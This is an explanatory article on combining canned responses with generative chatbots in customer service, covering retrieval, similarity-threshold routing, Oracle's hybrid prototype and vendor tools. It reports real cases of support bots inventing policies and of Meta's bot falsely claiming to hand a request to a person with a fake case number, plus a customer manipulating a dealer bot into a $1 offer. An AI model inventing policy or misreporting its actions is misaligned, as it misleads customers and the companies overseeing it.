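# Combining canned responses with generative chatbots to reduce invented answers in customer service

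## Why do customer-service chatbots invent answers, and what are canned responses meant to prevent?

Many companies use chatbots to answer customers' routine questions. Older chatbots choose from answers that staff wrote in advance. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that composes text piece by piece, so they can reply to almost anything a customer types, but some of what they write is false. A number of companies now combine the two methods. When the system recognises a question, it sends a canned response, which is a fixed answer that people wrote or approved beforehand. The language model answers everything else. These companies hope to reduce invented answers without going back to a chatbot that can handle only a short list of questions.

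In April 2025, a customer-support bot for the AI coding tool Cursor invented a company policy. Cursor had begun logging some users out when they switched between devices, and they wrote to support to ask why. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they got an email from "Sam", the bot, blaming a new login policy. eWeek quotes the bot's claim that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, apologised on Reddit and told customers they could use Cursor on several machines. A bug seems to have caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reprints a report from The Register, describes a timing error that opened unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere fixed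 it, refunded the developer who had raised the issue, and started labelling AI-written replies in its support email.

Truell was still looking into the logouts when he apologised, so the company probably had no correct explanation on file when the first customers wrote in. The honest reply would have been that nobody knew yet. The bot gave an explanation anyway, and it was believable because plenty of paid software limits the number of devices.

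### How a language model comes to write a false sentence

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the company's instructions, the customer's message and the reply so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a chatbot has written "You were logged out because". Most writing that starts this way goes on to give a reason, commonly a security rule, and seldom admits that the writer doesn't know. The chatbot is therefore likely to give a reason too, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the company has such a rule. Further training can make a model more likely to write "I don't know", but it doesn't add a check. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of countermeasures,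 report that researchers widely regard the randomness and uncertainty of text generation as a major source of hallucination.

Hallucination here means generated content that is false, or that the material given to the model does not support. Those two tests can disagree. Li and colleagues put the weight on plausible text that is factually wrong, illogical or at odds with what the user wanted. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, a study of chatbots for consumer complaints in India, put it on missing support. A bot that reels off a correct phone number from its training data passes the test of fact and fails the test of support. A company has reason to care about both, because a number that nobody approved may be right today and wrong after the next office move. (Some writers add a further term: PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for cases like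 Sam's, where a system fills a gap in its knowledge with something that sounds like policy. Such cases count as hallucinations under either test.)

Li and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to eliminate hallucination from generative models and see reducing it as the realistic goal. This is one reason to consider canned responses, which replace the generator for the questions they cover.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

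Companies usually keep a support bot to their own facts with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, the system searches a document store and gives the model the passages that look relevant. The company can change this material by editing the documents, without retraining the model. Anaokar and colleagues describe a typical set-up in which software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into numbers, finds the four closest to the customer's question, and passes them to a language model that writes the reply.

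Each of those steps can produce a false answer. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, except on sale items, which it only exchanges. A customer asks, "Can I get a refund on the boots I bought in the sale three weeks ago?" The right answer is no, but the shop will exchange them.

Errors can start when the software splits a document into chunks. For example, a shop's returns page might have one paragraph on the 30-day refund and another that reads "This does not apply to sale items, which we exchange." If the software cuts between the paragraphs, the exception ends up in its own chunk, where "this" refers to nothing and the word "refund" never appears.

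Next comes the embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. To compare two embeddings, systems commonly use cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The bottom is the lengths of the two lists multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

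Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the customer's question is (3, 4, 0), the chunk with the general refund rule is (4, 3, 0), and the stranded exception is (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5, so each similarity is the dot product divided by 25. The similarity between the question and the refund rule is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and between the question and the exception it is (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. The general rule scores twice as high as the exception, even though the correct answer depends on the exception.

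Retrieval then keeps only the highest-ranked chunks. If it keeps four, chunks on refund times, gift cards, postage and last year's returns policy could all score above the exception's 0.48. The model would then never receive the exception, and would reasonably write that three weeks is within the 30 days and a refund is fine.

Even when retrieval works and the model receives both the rule and the exception, it can still invent part of its answer. The model writes token by token, and the retrieved passages make a correct answer much more likely but don't prevent it from writing something else. The reply might correctly refuse the refund and then falsely add that the shop can offer store credit for 60 days. Anaokar and colleagues cite earlier research in which RAG systems hallucinated even though they had retrieved the right text.

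The researchers built five versions of the complaints bot on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that companies often use, and had another language model play the customer. The plain RAG version produced 0.82 serious hallucinations per reply, and 60% of its chats contained at least one. Telling the model to stay within the retrieved text made little difference, with 0.77 per reply and 63% of chats affected. The best version, which split the work among several specialised roles, still produced 0.42 per reply and affected 47% of chats. I would not rely on the absolute numbers.

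A language model did the counting, and when people checked its work on other chats, only a little over half of the passages it had flagged were real hallucinations. Larger and newer models may also do better. The comparison between versions is more useful than the counts, and it suggests that telling a chatbot to stick to the documents is weak protection against invented answers.

A RAG bot that reproduces its source perfectly can still give a false answer if the source is wrong. In July 2026 the Australian toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a subscriber that their subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo, and the true price was $69.50 for the same 48 rolls. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that when the customer wrote back to check, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figures and apologised for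 "unclear messaging". The company then shut the agent down. The customer was replying to the company's own email, so the model probably had the false price in its input and repeated it, although trade reports presented the case as AI lying to customers.

### Four kinds of bad answer

These failures call for different remedies, and a canned response helps with some much more than others.

Some answers are invented outright, like Cursor's device limit. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar case from April 2026. A video creator who wanted to change a page name on Facebook asked Meta's support bot to pass the request to a person. The bot replied that it was doing so and gave a case number, but when questioned, it said the number was fake. A canned response prevents this kind of error wherever the system uses one, because the bot doesn't write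 any new text. It can't open a support ticket, but it could have accurately explained how to reach a person.

Other answers lack support in the retrieved text, whether or not they are true. In a chat about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura, the bot that Anaokar and colleagues tested gave out two phone numbers that were not in the passages it had received. A canned response prevents this problem too, because someone can look up the number once and every customer then gets that number.

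An off-policy answer promises or states something that the company's rules do not allow, whether or not the bot invented it. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because the offer was too good. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a business that refunded a customer's deposit and cancelled the order because a code from its chatbot was not valid. Off-policy answers can also be invented. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, made up a bereavement-fare rule, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for it in 2024. A canned response prevents off-policy answers if the person who approves it knows the policy and keeps the text up to date. Customers also can't persuade a canned response to offer something else, which matters because some try. Mitchell mentions a man who got a dealership's bot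 to agree to sell him a Chevrolet for $1.

Chatbots also give answers that are true but irrelevant. In *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, recounts asking Olive, the AI assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, for the price of a product. Olive instead checked whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees. Canned responses do not prevent such answers and may well make them more common, because a fixed text cannot adapt to the question. For example, a customer who asks about a repair might receive an accurate but useless paragraph about refunds.

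### How the older chatbots worked

Before language models could write passable replies, most support bots worked by matching each message to an intent, a category of customer request such as "reset password" or "track parcel". Designers listed the intents and wrote an answer for each. They then used example messages to train a classifier, a program that scores each intent for every new message, so that "I forgot my password" and "it won't let me log in" would both lead to "reset password". If the best score was high enough, the bot sent that intent's fixed text. Otherwise, it asked the customer to rephrase or passed the conversation to a person. Simpler bots used keywords or a decision tree instead of a classifier.

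In the imaginary shop, the chatbot would ideally match the question about the boots to an intent such as "refund for sale item", and the customer would read, "We exchange sale items within 30 days, but we do not refund them." The chatbot doesn't need to find the exception through a search, because someone who knew about it has already put it in the answer.

With canned responses, the company knows the wording in advance. A lawyer can read every answer before any customer does, customers with the same intent get the same text, and a correction in one place reaches everybody. But the text can still be bad, or irrelevant to what the customer wants. In early 2026, customers complained that Olive, Woolworths' assistant, was rambling about its mother. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that one customer gave a date of birth when asked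 and was then told that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Although this resembled a hallucination, Woolworths explained that a team member had written the birthday responses several years earlier to make Olive more personable. Gal thinks anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree. Once Woolworths knew about the problem, it removed the script, a fix that isn't available when a chatbot invents a policy.

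Canned responses cover only some of what customers ask. Every intent needs example messages and an answer that someone maintains, so companies write them only for common questions. A customer might write, "I bought the boots in the sale with a gift card and one sole has come off." This involves sale items, gift cards and faulty goods, and separate answers about each may not resolve the customer's problem. When a message falls outside its list, the bot can only apologise or send the closest answer it has. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman about getting the same canned reply several times while the fault persisted. Warrick, who thought the reply was probably AI-generated, gave up on the tool.

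### The proposal, and what it takes for granted

The hybrid design is meant to use known wording for common questions while letting a language model handle the rest. If the system recognises a question with high confidence, it sends the canned response. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, usually with RAG. The software company Oracle has built a system like this. The design protects customers only if three assumptions hold.

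A canned response only helps if the system recognises the question correctly. Many systems judge this by the same cosine similarity that RAG uses, comparing the customer's question with stored ones, but two questions with high similarity can have different answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the stored question "How do I request a refund?" has the embedding (4, 3, 0) and a customer's question "How do I cancel my refund request?" has (2, 2, 1). The dot product is 14 and the lengths are 5 and 3, so the similarity is 14/15, or about 0.93. This is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, not a 93% chance that the stored answer is right. A system that sends the stored answer whenever the similarity is above 0.9 would tell this customer how to request a refund when they want to cancel their request.

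Canned responses also have to be accurate and kept up to date. If Who Gives A Crap had pasted the mistyped price into a canned response, every subscriber who asked about the increase could have received the wrong price.

The remaining assumption is that the system safely handles questions without an approved answer. Canned responses don't help with these questions. The same generator answers them and can go wrong in the same ways. They may even be harder on average, since companies write canned responses for what customers ask most, and their documents are likely to cover the rest less thoroughly. Cursor could have had an approved answer of "yes" to "Can I use Cursor on two computers?" But the customers who heard from Sam were asking why the software kept logging them out, and Cursor did not yet have an answer to approve.

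## How does a hybrid system choose between a canned response and a generated answer?

Pattnayak, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid AI for Responsive Multi-Turn Online Conversations with Novel Dynamic Routing*, describe a prototype they built at Oracle to answer questions about the company's cloud services. It gives each customer message a single similarity score for how closely it matches a list of intents. A high score leads to a canned response and a low score to RAG. For scores in between, a language model merges the canned response with the RAG answer.

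The researchers wanted speed and low cost as well as accuracy. In their tests, a canned response took about 65 milliseconds and a RAG answer about 380, so the system became faster and cheaper as it could answer more questions with stored responses. Some of its rules make more sense as ways to save time than as ways to prevent false answers.

### From a message to a score

The software uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn messages into embeddings. BERT doesn't write replies. Pattnayak and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 35,000 support conversations that Oracle had collected over six months.

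The latest message may not contain enough information to choose a response. For example, a customer might ask how to set up autoscaling, which adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes, and then write, "How do I turn it off?" To work out what "it" refers to, the system keeps the most recent questions and replies. One model condenses them into an embedding. Another combines this with the embedding of the new message, giving more weight to the earlier turns that seem relevant, and produces a single embedding for the message in its context.

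The system then computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and the stored embedding of every intent, and keeps the highest:

c = the largest value of cos(Context, Eᵢ) over all intents i

Here Context is the embedding of the message with its history, and Eᵢ is the embedding of intent i. The confidence score is c, and the winning intent is the one whose canned response the system may send. To pick a route, the router needs only this score, the winning intent and that intent's thresholds.

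Because the chat history affects the score, the system can route the same message differently in different chats. "How do I turn it off?" might get a canned response after a question about autoscaling and a generated answer after one about an obscure topic. The history can also cause errors. Pattnayak and colleagues mention a chat in which the system kept treating messages as billing questions after the customer had moved on to a technical problem.

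The router uses only the highest score. Suppose a message scores 0.91 for "reset my password" and 0.90 for "change the password rules for my team". The system sends the instructions for resetting a password, although it has almost no basis for preferring them. Oracle's *Tune Intent Resolution Before Publishing*, a guide for people who build bots with its commercial chatbot software, describes a "win margin" setting that handles such near-ties better. When several intents pass the threshold with similar scores, the bot lists them and the customer picks one. This adds a step for the customer, but it avoids a guess.

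### What happens at each score

By default, the prototype sends the canned response alone when the score is above 0.85. If the score is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.85, it blends the canned response with a RAG answer. At 0.5 or below, it sends the RAG answer alone. Pattnayak and colleagues give scores for four sample questions, which the default rules handle as follows.

| Question | Score | What the customer gets |
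|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my password? | 0.95 | Canned response |
| Can you elaborate on scaling options? (a follow-up) | 0.75 | Blend |
| What are the steps to integrate autoscaling? | 0.70 | Blend |
| What are compliance requirements for data? | 0.40 | RAG answer |

The researchers call questions that score 0.5 or less "out-of-domain", which is slightly misleading. A question about compliance requirements for data, for example, is outside the list of intents, but customers of a cloud provider like Oracle have good reason to ask it, and the company's documents may answer it.

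The threshold of 0.85 has little meaning outside this system. Oracle recommends a threshold of 0.70 or higher for its commercial software, while *Thresholds*, a help page from the chatbot company Cognigy, gives a default of 0.4. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), which tests caches that reuse an old answer when a new question is similar enough, includes a program that requires a similarity of 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. A lower threshold is not necessarily less strict, because different models spread their scores over different ranges. A company that copied the 0.85 threshold into a system with another embedding model could send canned responses to nearly every question or to almost none.

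A company would want to know how often a score above the threshold leads to a wrong answer. The same tests of semantic caches start with limits on this error rate of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and a method passes only if it stays within the limit in every run. Pattnayak and colleagues start every intent at a threshold of 0.85, which they do not tie to any target error rate, and rely on customer ratings to correct it.

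### Blending two answers

For scores in the middle band, Pattnayak and colleagues write the final answer as

R_f = LLM(c · R_c, (1 − c) · R_r)

where R_c is the canned response, R_r is the RAG answer and LLM is the language model that combines them. For the question about integrating autoscaling, c is 0.70, so the canned response has a weight of 0.70 and the RAG answer 0.30.

This can't be a literal weighted average, although it looks like one, because a paragraph can't be multiplied by 0.70. Averaging would be a bad idea even where the texts contain numbers. If the canned response gives 5 days for a refund and the RAG answer gives 10, the weighted average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 days, which neither text supports.

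The software pastes both texts and their weights into a prompt, which has slots for the customer's query, "Response 1", "Confidence 1", "Response 2" and "Confidence 2". The prompt instructs the model to emphasise the response with the higher confidence, add useful material from the other one, and use the scores to balance them "proportionally". The model then writes a new answer. No calculation ensures that a canned response with a 70% weight supplies 70% of that answer, and the model can leave out a sentence from the canned response or add one that appears in neither text.

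The prompt also omits the most important fact, which is that people have approved the canned response. Both the canned response and the RAG answer appear as numbered responses with a score. An instruction such as "Response 1 is company policy, so do not contradict it" would be clearer than the weights, though no more binding. The designers also ask for "factual correctness", but the template has no slot for the passages that RAG retrieved, so the model has nothing to check the facts against. If the two responses disagree, the model can only go by the weights, how plausible each response sounds, or what it learned in training.

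The weights are questionable. The score c measures how closely the message resembles an intent, so 1 − c doesn't measure the quality of the RAG answer, although the prompt presents it as a confidence score for that answer. A RAG answer copied accurately from the right page would still get 0.30 if the message scored 0.70 against some intent.

Since blending only happens when c is above 0.5, the canned response always has the larger weight in a blend. At a score of 0.51, it gets 0.51 and the RAG answer gets 0.49, but at 0.50 it isn't used at all. So a message that barely resembles the intent still produces a prompt that favours the intent's canned response. In the imaginary shop, the question about the boots might match the general intent "get a refund" with a score of 0.6. The model would then be instructed to favour the 30-day refund rule over a RAG answer that correctly mentioned the exception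 for sale items.

It is also doubtful that language models adjust their answers properly when given a number for how far to trust a source. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* by adding a predictor's hint to four-option multiple-choice questions and stating how often the predictor was right. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the option it names by 3r/(1 − r). That factor is about 0.16 at 5% accuracy and 57 at 95%, so raising the stated accuracy from the lower figure to the higher should multiply the odds by about 360.

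The models changed far less, on average by the equivalent of multiplying the odds by about 4 for Qwen 3.5 2B and by about 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models became more likely to choose the hinted option even when the researchers had said the predictor was right 0% of the time, so any hint should have counted against that option.

The order of the two texts may matter too. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions, only one of which was correct. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last in the prompt. Most models made less use of warnings that the wrong source was unreliable, such as a note that its observations were incomplete or corrupted, than of dates showing which source was newer. Oracle's formula puts the canned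 response first. If the software fills the slots in the same order, the RAG answer comes last and may have more influence than its weight suggests.

Neither experiment involved merging two paragraphs, and all the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A strong current model would probably follow the weights better. Oracle's prototype used GPT-3, which is now very old, along with other models. An easy test would be to swap the two confidence scores, keep the texts the same, and see how much the blended answers change. Pattnayak and colleagues do not report such a test, and they leave measuring each module's contribution to future work.

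The timings are also puzzling. A blend needs a finished RAG answer and then another call to a language model, so it should take longer than RAG alone. But for questions in the blending category, the hybrid system averaged 182 milliseconds, while the plain RAG system averaged 381. Perhaps the hybrid system reused stored answers for many of these questions. If so, some of the good results for blended answers may not have come from blending.

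### The least familiar questions

Under these rules, the language model has more freedom when the system recognises a question less well. The password question scores 0.95, so the model writes nothing. At 0.70 it rewrites an approved text, and at 0.40 it writes the whole answer. The router cannot decline to answer, ask what the customer meant or pass the chat to a person.

There is a reasonable case for using RAG at low scores. A low score only shows that the message doesn't resemble any intent on the list, and turning the customer away would be a waste if the documents cover the subject. Pattnayak and colleagues report that their system answered most of these questions correctly, though how they measured this matters a lot. But the score doesn't show whether the documents contain an answer. A customer who asks about data compliance and one who asks about an outage that started ten minutes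 ago might both score 0.40. The system would write an answer for both, even though nobody has documented the outage yet. The Cursor customers who asked about their logouts were also asking about a problem that hadn't been documented.

A router can check the documents for a close match to the question before the model writes an answer. *EverydayGPT* (2026) describes a question-answering system that retrieves the ten nearest passages and measures how far each is from the question. If the nearest passage is more than 1.5 away, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise, it tries to extract an answer from the passages and sends it if its confidence score passes a threshold. If extraction fails, a language model writes the answer when the nearest passage is within 1.0, and the system refuses when it is farther away. Distances can be wrong in the same ways as similarity scores, so this check will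 miss some unanswerable questions, but Oracle's rules would let every unanswerable question through.

A hybrid system can also bring in a person when confidence is low. The router in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement* (2025) uses an estimate of how reliable an answer is likely to be. When the estimate is high, a local model answers alone. As the estimate falls, the router moves on to RAG, then to a larger model, and finally to a human. In Oracle's design, by contrast, low confidence leads to less human control over the wording.

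Commercial products also have such routes. With Cognigy's default settings, an intent that scores between 0.2 and 0.4 can trigger a question such as "Did you mean to book a flight?" If the score is lower, the bot replies that it isn't sure what the customer means. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, is closer to Oracle's design because it can use a language model to answer. According to Microsoft's *Use generative answers in topics*, the bot first looks for a matching topic that the company has set up. If there isn't one, it tries to generate an answer from the company's documents. If that fails, it uses a fallback, which asks the customer to try again and attempts to pass the chat to a person. Oracle's prototype has the first two steps but not the fallback.

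Pattnayak and colleagues seem to know about this gap, since they list better fallback mechanisms for ambiguous and low-confidence questions as future work. One of their examples mentions customers "being redirected to general support", but none of the routing rules would send anyone there.

### How customer ratings move the threshold

After each reply, the prototype invites the customer to give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Every 100 interactions, it uses these ratings to change the score an intent needs before the system sends its canned response alone:

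new threshold = old threshold + λ × (negative rate − positive rate)

The negative and positive rates are the numbers of negative and positive ratings, each divided by the total number of queries, including unrated ones. The constant λ (lambda) sets how strongly the ratings affect the threshold, but Pattnayak and colleagues do not give its value. The threshold rises when negative ratings outnumber positive ones and falls when the reverse is true. A higher threshold means the system sends the canned response alone less often. The lower boundary, below which the system uses RAG alone instead of blending, stays at 0.5.

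Suppose λ is 0.05, and that 10% of interactions get a thumbs up and 2% a thumbs down, which a company would probably be happy with. Each update changes the threshold by 0.05 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.004. After 25 updates, or 2,500 interactions, it has fallen from 0.85 to 0.75.

If the ratings stay the same, the threshold keeps falling and reaches 0.698 after 38 updates. The question about integrating autoscaling, with its score of 0.70, would now get the canned response alone if it matched this intent. After 88 updates, the threshold is 0.498, which is below the fixed boundary of 0.5. The blending band has disappeared, and a score of 0.499 meets the conditions for both the canned response alone and RAG alone. The published rule sets no minimum to prevent this, and no maximum. With the two rates reversed, the threshold would pass 1 after 38 updates, and since a cosine similarity can't be higher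 than 1, the system would never send that canned response alone again.

In practice, the ratings would probably change as the threshold fell. A lower threshold lets in worse matches, so more customers complain, and the threshold stops falling when the negative rate equals the positive rate, the only point at which the rule doesn't change it. If 6% of customers press thumbs up and 6% press thumbs down, the system makes no change, even though half of the customers who gave a rating were unhappy. If 6% press thumbs up and only 1% press thumbs down, it lowers the threshold and accepts worse matches.

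That is a strange target for a system meant to prevent false answers, because it lets one satisfied customer offset one dissatisfied customer. A wrong answer about a refund can cost much more than a right answer saves, especially when the alternative to a canned response is a RAG answer that may also be right. A company could make the rule more cautious by giving complaints more weight. If each complaint counted nine times, the example would give 0.05 × (9 × 0.02 − 0.10) = +0.004, so the same ratings would raise the threshold instead of lowering it. The threshold would stop changing when one rating in ten was negative.

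How fast the threshold changes depends on how many people give ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found that only 0.6% of turns got a thumbs up or down. At that rate, 100 interactions would produce 0.6 ratings on average, and more than half of the updates would have no ratings to use. Over 2,500 interactions there would be about 15 ratings, and even if all of them were positive, the threshold in the example would fall by only 0.0075. Shoppers may give ratings more often than developers, but if a company gets few ratings, a small λ will leave the threshold nearly fixed, while a large one will let a handful of people move it a long way.

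The ratings also measure how customers feel about an answer, and customers often can't tell whether it is true. Nam and colleagues point out that someone may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. In the imaginary shop, a customer who reads that the sale boots qualify for a refund will be delighted, at least until the refund fails to arrive. A customer who reads the correct canned response, that the shop only exchanges sale items, may well press thumbs down. Enough of those ratings would raise the threshold for that intent, and more customers would get an answer that a language model had written or rewritten. The rule would then be moving people away from an accurate approved answer because they didn't like the policy. (Something similar happened at Oracle, where a user gave a correct answer a bad rating because it had arrived slowly.)

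Pattnayak and colleagues give an example where the rule should help. Customers ask, "Why am I seeing high costs for my Oracle Autonomous Database instance?" and get a canned response about computing power, storage and type of workload. Many rate it badly because it leaves out automatic scaling, free-tier limits and the company's pricing policies. The low ratings raise the threshold, and the system starts using retrieval for more complex questions about cost.

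But raising the threshold doesn't remove a weak canned response. Suppose the question scores 0.90 and the threshold rises to 0.91. The system now blends the canned response with a RAG answer, and the prompt gives the canned response a weight of 0.90. However bad the ratings get, this question will never go to RAG alone, because its score is above the fixed boundary of 0.5. Someone has to rewrite the canned response to fix the answer properly.

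Whenever staff update an intent, its threshold and those of the intents that depend on it return to 0.85. This limits how far thresholds can drift in a company that revises its answers often. It also erases any adjustments made in response to complaints, which is sensible if staff have just fixed the answer but less so if they have changed something else.

### Where new canned responses come from

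The prototype also helps identify questions that need a canned response. It logs the questions it couldn't resolve and groups them by meaning. Once a group passes a set size, the system flags it, and subject-matter experts check the proposed intent before it goes into the store. Pattnayak and colleagues give the example of customers asking how to copy files in Oracle's storage service to another region. No intent covers this at first, so the questions score low. When enough customers have asked, experts write the steps, and later customers get them as a canned response.

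Microsoft similarly recommends that companies using Copilot Studio track messages that match no topic, then either add those phrases to an existing topic or create a new one. A low score can mean that the company has no answer, or that it has one but the system did not recognise the wording. In the second case, adding the phrase to the existing topic saves staff from maintaining a duplicate answer.

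The experts are an important safeguard because messages are grouped by similarity, so messages about requesting a refund and about cancelling a request could easily end up in the same group. A person who reads them can see that they need different answers.

This process helps least with new or rare problems. Customers who ask about a new problem get a generated answer until the group of questions is large enough and an expert has done the work. Questions that only a few people ask each year may never form a large enough group, even if a wrong answer would be expensive. It's also unclear which questions the system counts as unresolved. RAG replies to every low-scoring question, and a customer who believes a false reply has no reason to ask again or complain, so the question could look resolved in the log.

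The researchers say their system adapts "without manual intervention", which is true of the thresholds but not of the canned responses, which experts must approve. An expert may check an answer carefully for the questions they are shown, but a run of good ratings then lowers the threshold, and the system starts sending the answer to customers with other questions without anyone having to approve the change. A company could require the same experts to review it, or at least set a minimum below which the threshold can't fall without their agreement.

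## What other designs restrict what the model may say?

Oracle's prototype lets the language model write freely when the score is low but gives it no influence over the wording when the score is high. Makers of commercial chatbot software offer other designs that let the model fill in a detail, reword an approved sentence, or write the whole reply under instructions.

Suppose the imaginary shop takes back opened items within 30 days if the customer hasn't used them, but never takes back opened socks or underwear. A customer asks, "Can I return an opened item?" The table gives a possible reply from each design, starting with the one where the model controls the least of the wording. (An FAQ entry is a stored question with its answer.)

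| Design | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Approved text, word for word | You can return an opened item within 30 days if you haven't used it. We don't take back opened socks or underwear. |
| Approved template with filled-in fields | You can return your rain jacket until 14 March if you haven't used it. |
| Approved text, rephrased by a model | No problem! As long as you haven't used it, you have 30 days to send it back. |
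| Answer generated from retrieved FAQ entries | Yes, within 30 days if you haven't used it. We'll email you a free returns label. |
| Free generation | Of course! Just bring it to any of our shops with your receipt. |

The rephrased reply omits the exception for socks and underwear. The free returns label comes from an FAQ entry about faulty goods and doesn't apply here. The freely generated reply leaves out every condition. The approved texts can fail too. If the customer means a parcel that was already open when it arrived, the fixed text answers the wrong question. If the software looks up the wrong order, the template gives the wrong date.

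### Fixed replies before today's chatbots

Google's Smart Reply, which the company's engineers described in 2016, suggested short answers to emails. A neural network ranked replies from a fixed set, and the user could pick one of the top few. A bad suggestion did little harm, because the user read it before sending anything.

Around 2020, researchers at Facebook used fixed replies for safety. Their chatbots had learned from online conversations and were sometimes offensive. A classifier checked the user's messages and the bot's draft replies. If it flagged either, the bot sent a stock line offering to change the subject.

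Oracle's prototype sends fixed text when a question resembles a listed intent, whereas Facebook's bots sent it when a message looked dangerous. A shop may need both triggers. If a customer asks whether a damaged heater is safe to use, the question probably doesn't resemble any listed intent, so Oracle's rules would let the model write the whole answer. A trigger based on risk would send approved safety advice instead.

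### Approved text, word for word

Regulations or strict brand rules require some companies to answer certain questions in pre-approved words, according to *Implement exact match with Amazon Lex QnAIntent* (2024), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon Lex, its software for building chatbots, has a setting for this called "Exact Response". A company loads questions and answers into a search index, and when the setting is on, Lex returns the stored answer unchanged. Otherwise, a language model writes an answer from the search results.

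AWS's promise of an "exact" answer covers the wording, but AWS gives no figure for how often Lex picks the right entry. In the guide's sample data for an invented hotel chain, one entry gives the check-out time as 11am and says late check-out may be available on request. Another adds that late check-out costs half a day's room rate. A guest who asks, "Can I check out at 2pm?" could plausibly get either approved answer, but only the second mentions the charge.

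The setting turns a store of answers on or off, so it doesn't choose between fixed and generated text for each question. A company that wants that choice can use QnABot, a ready-made chatbot design. According to AWS, QnABot first searches a bank of questions and answers, along with any stored text passages. If nothing matches, it can pass the question to a separate RAG system. This resembles Oracle's design without the blending.

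The chip company NVIDIA makes NeMo Guardrails, a software library for controlling chatbots. Designers write example messages for each intent and a "flow" that sets which bot message should follow. If they have also written the text of that message, the bot sends it exactly, as NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains. To identify the intent, the software finds the five example messages most similar to the customer's and puts them in a prompt that asks the language model to name it. The model therefore can't change the wording of a prewritten message, such as a returns policy, but it can name the wrong intent and cause the bot to send the wrong message.

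The guarantee also doesn't cover every message. If no flow covers the intent, the model chooses the next step, and if nobody has written a message for that step, the model writes it. In NVIDIA's example, "Hello!" takes one call to the model and gets fixed text, while "What is the capital of France?" takes three calls and gets an answer the model wrote. Designers could easily miss this gap. If they misspelled the name of a message in a flow, they might get no warning, because the bot would still produce a fluent reply.

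If designers write several versions of a message, the software picks one at random. This works well for greetings. But if a shop adds new wording for its returns policy and forgets to delete the old wording, some customers will still get the old version.

### Templates with filled-in fields

Unlike fixed text, a template can tell customers the return deadline for their own order if the software fills in the date from the shop's records. Parlant, a framework for building customer-service agents, supports such templates but chooses them in an unusual way.

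Parlant's *Canned Responses* describes a process in which a language model first drafts a reply that the customer never sees. The software then finds approved templates that resemble the draft and fills in their fields, and the model selects the one that fits the draft best. Parlant therefore compares a possible answer with stored answers, whereas the router in Oracle's prototype compares the customer's question with stored intents. Comparing answers helps with messages such as "Do you have it in stock?", where the right reply depends on facts that aren't in the question.

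A false draft can also lead to a false canned response. Parlant's example responses include both "Yep, we have it" and an apology for having just sold the last ones. If the model wrongly drafts that the item is in stock, the closest approved text will be wrong too. In the imaginary shop, a draft that allows the return of opened socks could match the approved response "Yes, you can return that", which staff wrote for jackets.

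Parlant has a good partial remedy, which is never to select a template that refers to a field whose value is missing. For example, it can't send "Your refund {refund number} is on its way" unless some part of the system has supplied a refund number, but it could send "Your refund is on its way" without one. A company can therefore use fields to require evidence for a claim, even when the customer doesn't need the number. However, Parlant only checks that a value exists, so a number from the wrong order would pass.

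In Parlant's strict mode, the bot can send only canned responses, and if none fits, it sends a "no-match" message. Some of Parlant's features still allow unapproved text, so its description of canned responses as "completely eliminating the risk of even subtle unwanted or hallucinated outputs" is too strong. A template can contain a "generative" field, which the model fills from the conversation. This does little harm in "Can I ask why you'd like to return {item name}?", but a generative field for the return deadline would allow an invented date inside an approved sentence. Software tools can also supply complete candidate replies that no one has approved. To get the full guarantee, a company would have to forbid both generative fields and replies supplied by tools.

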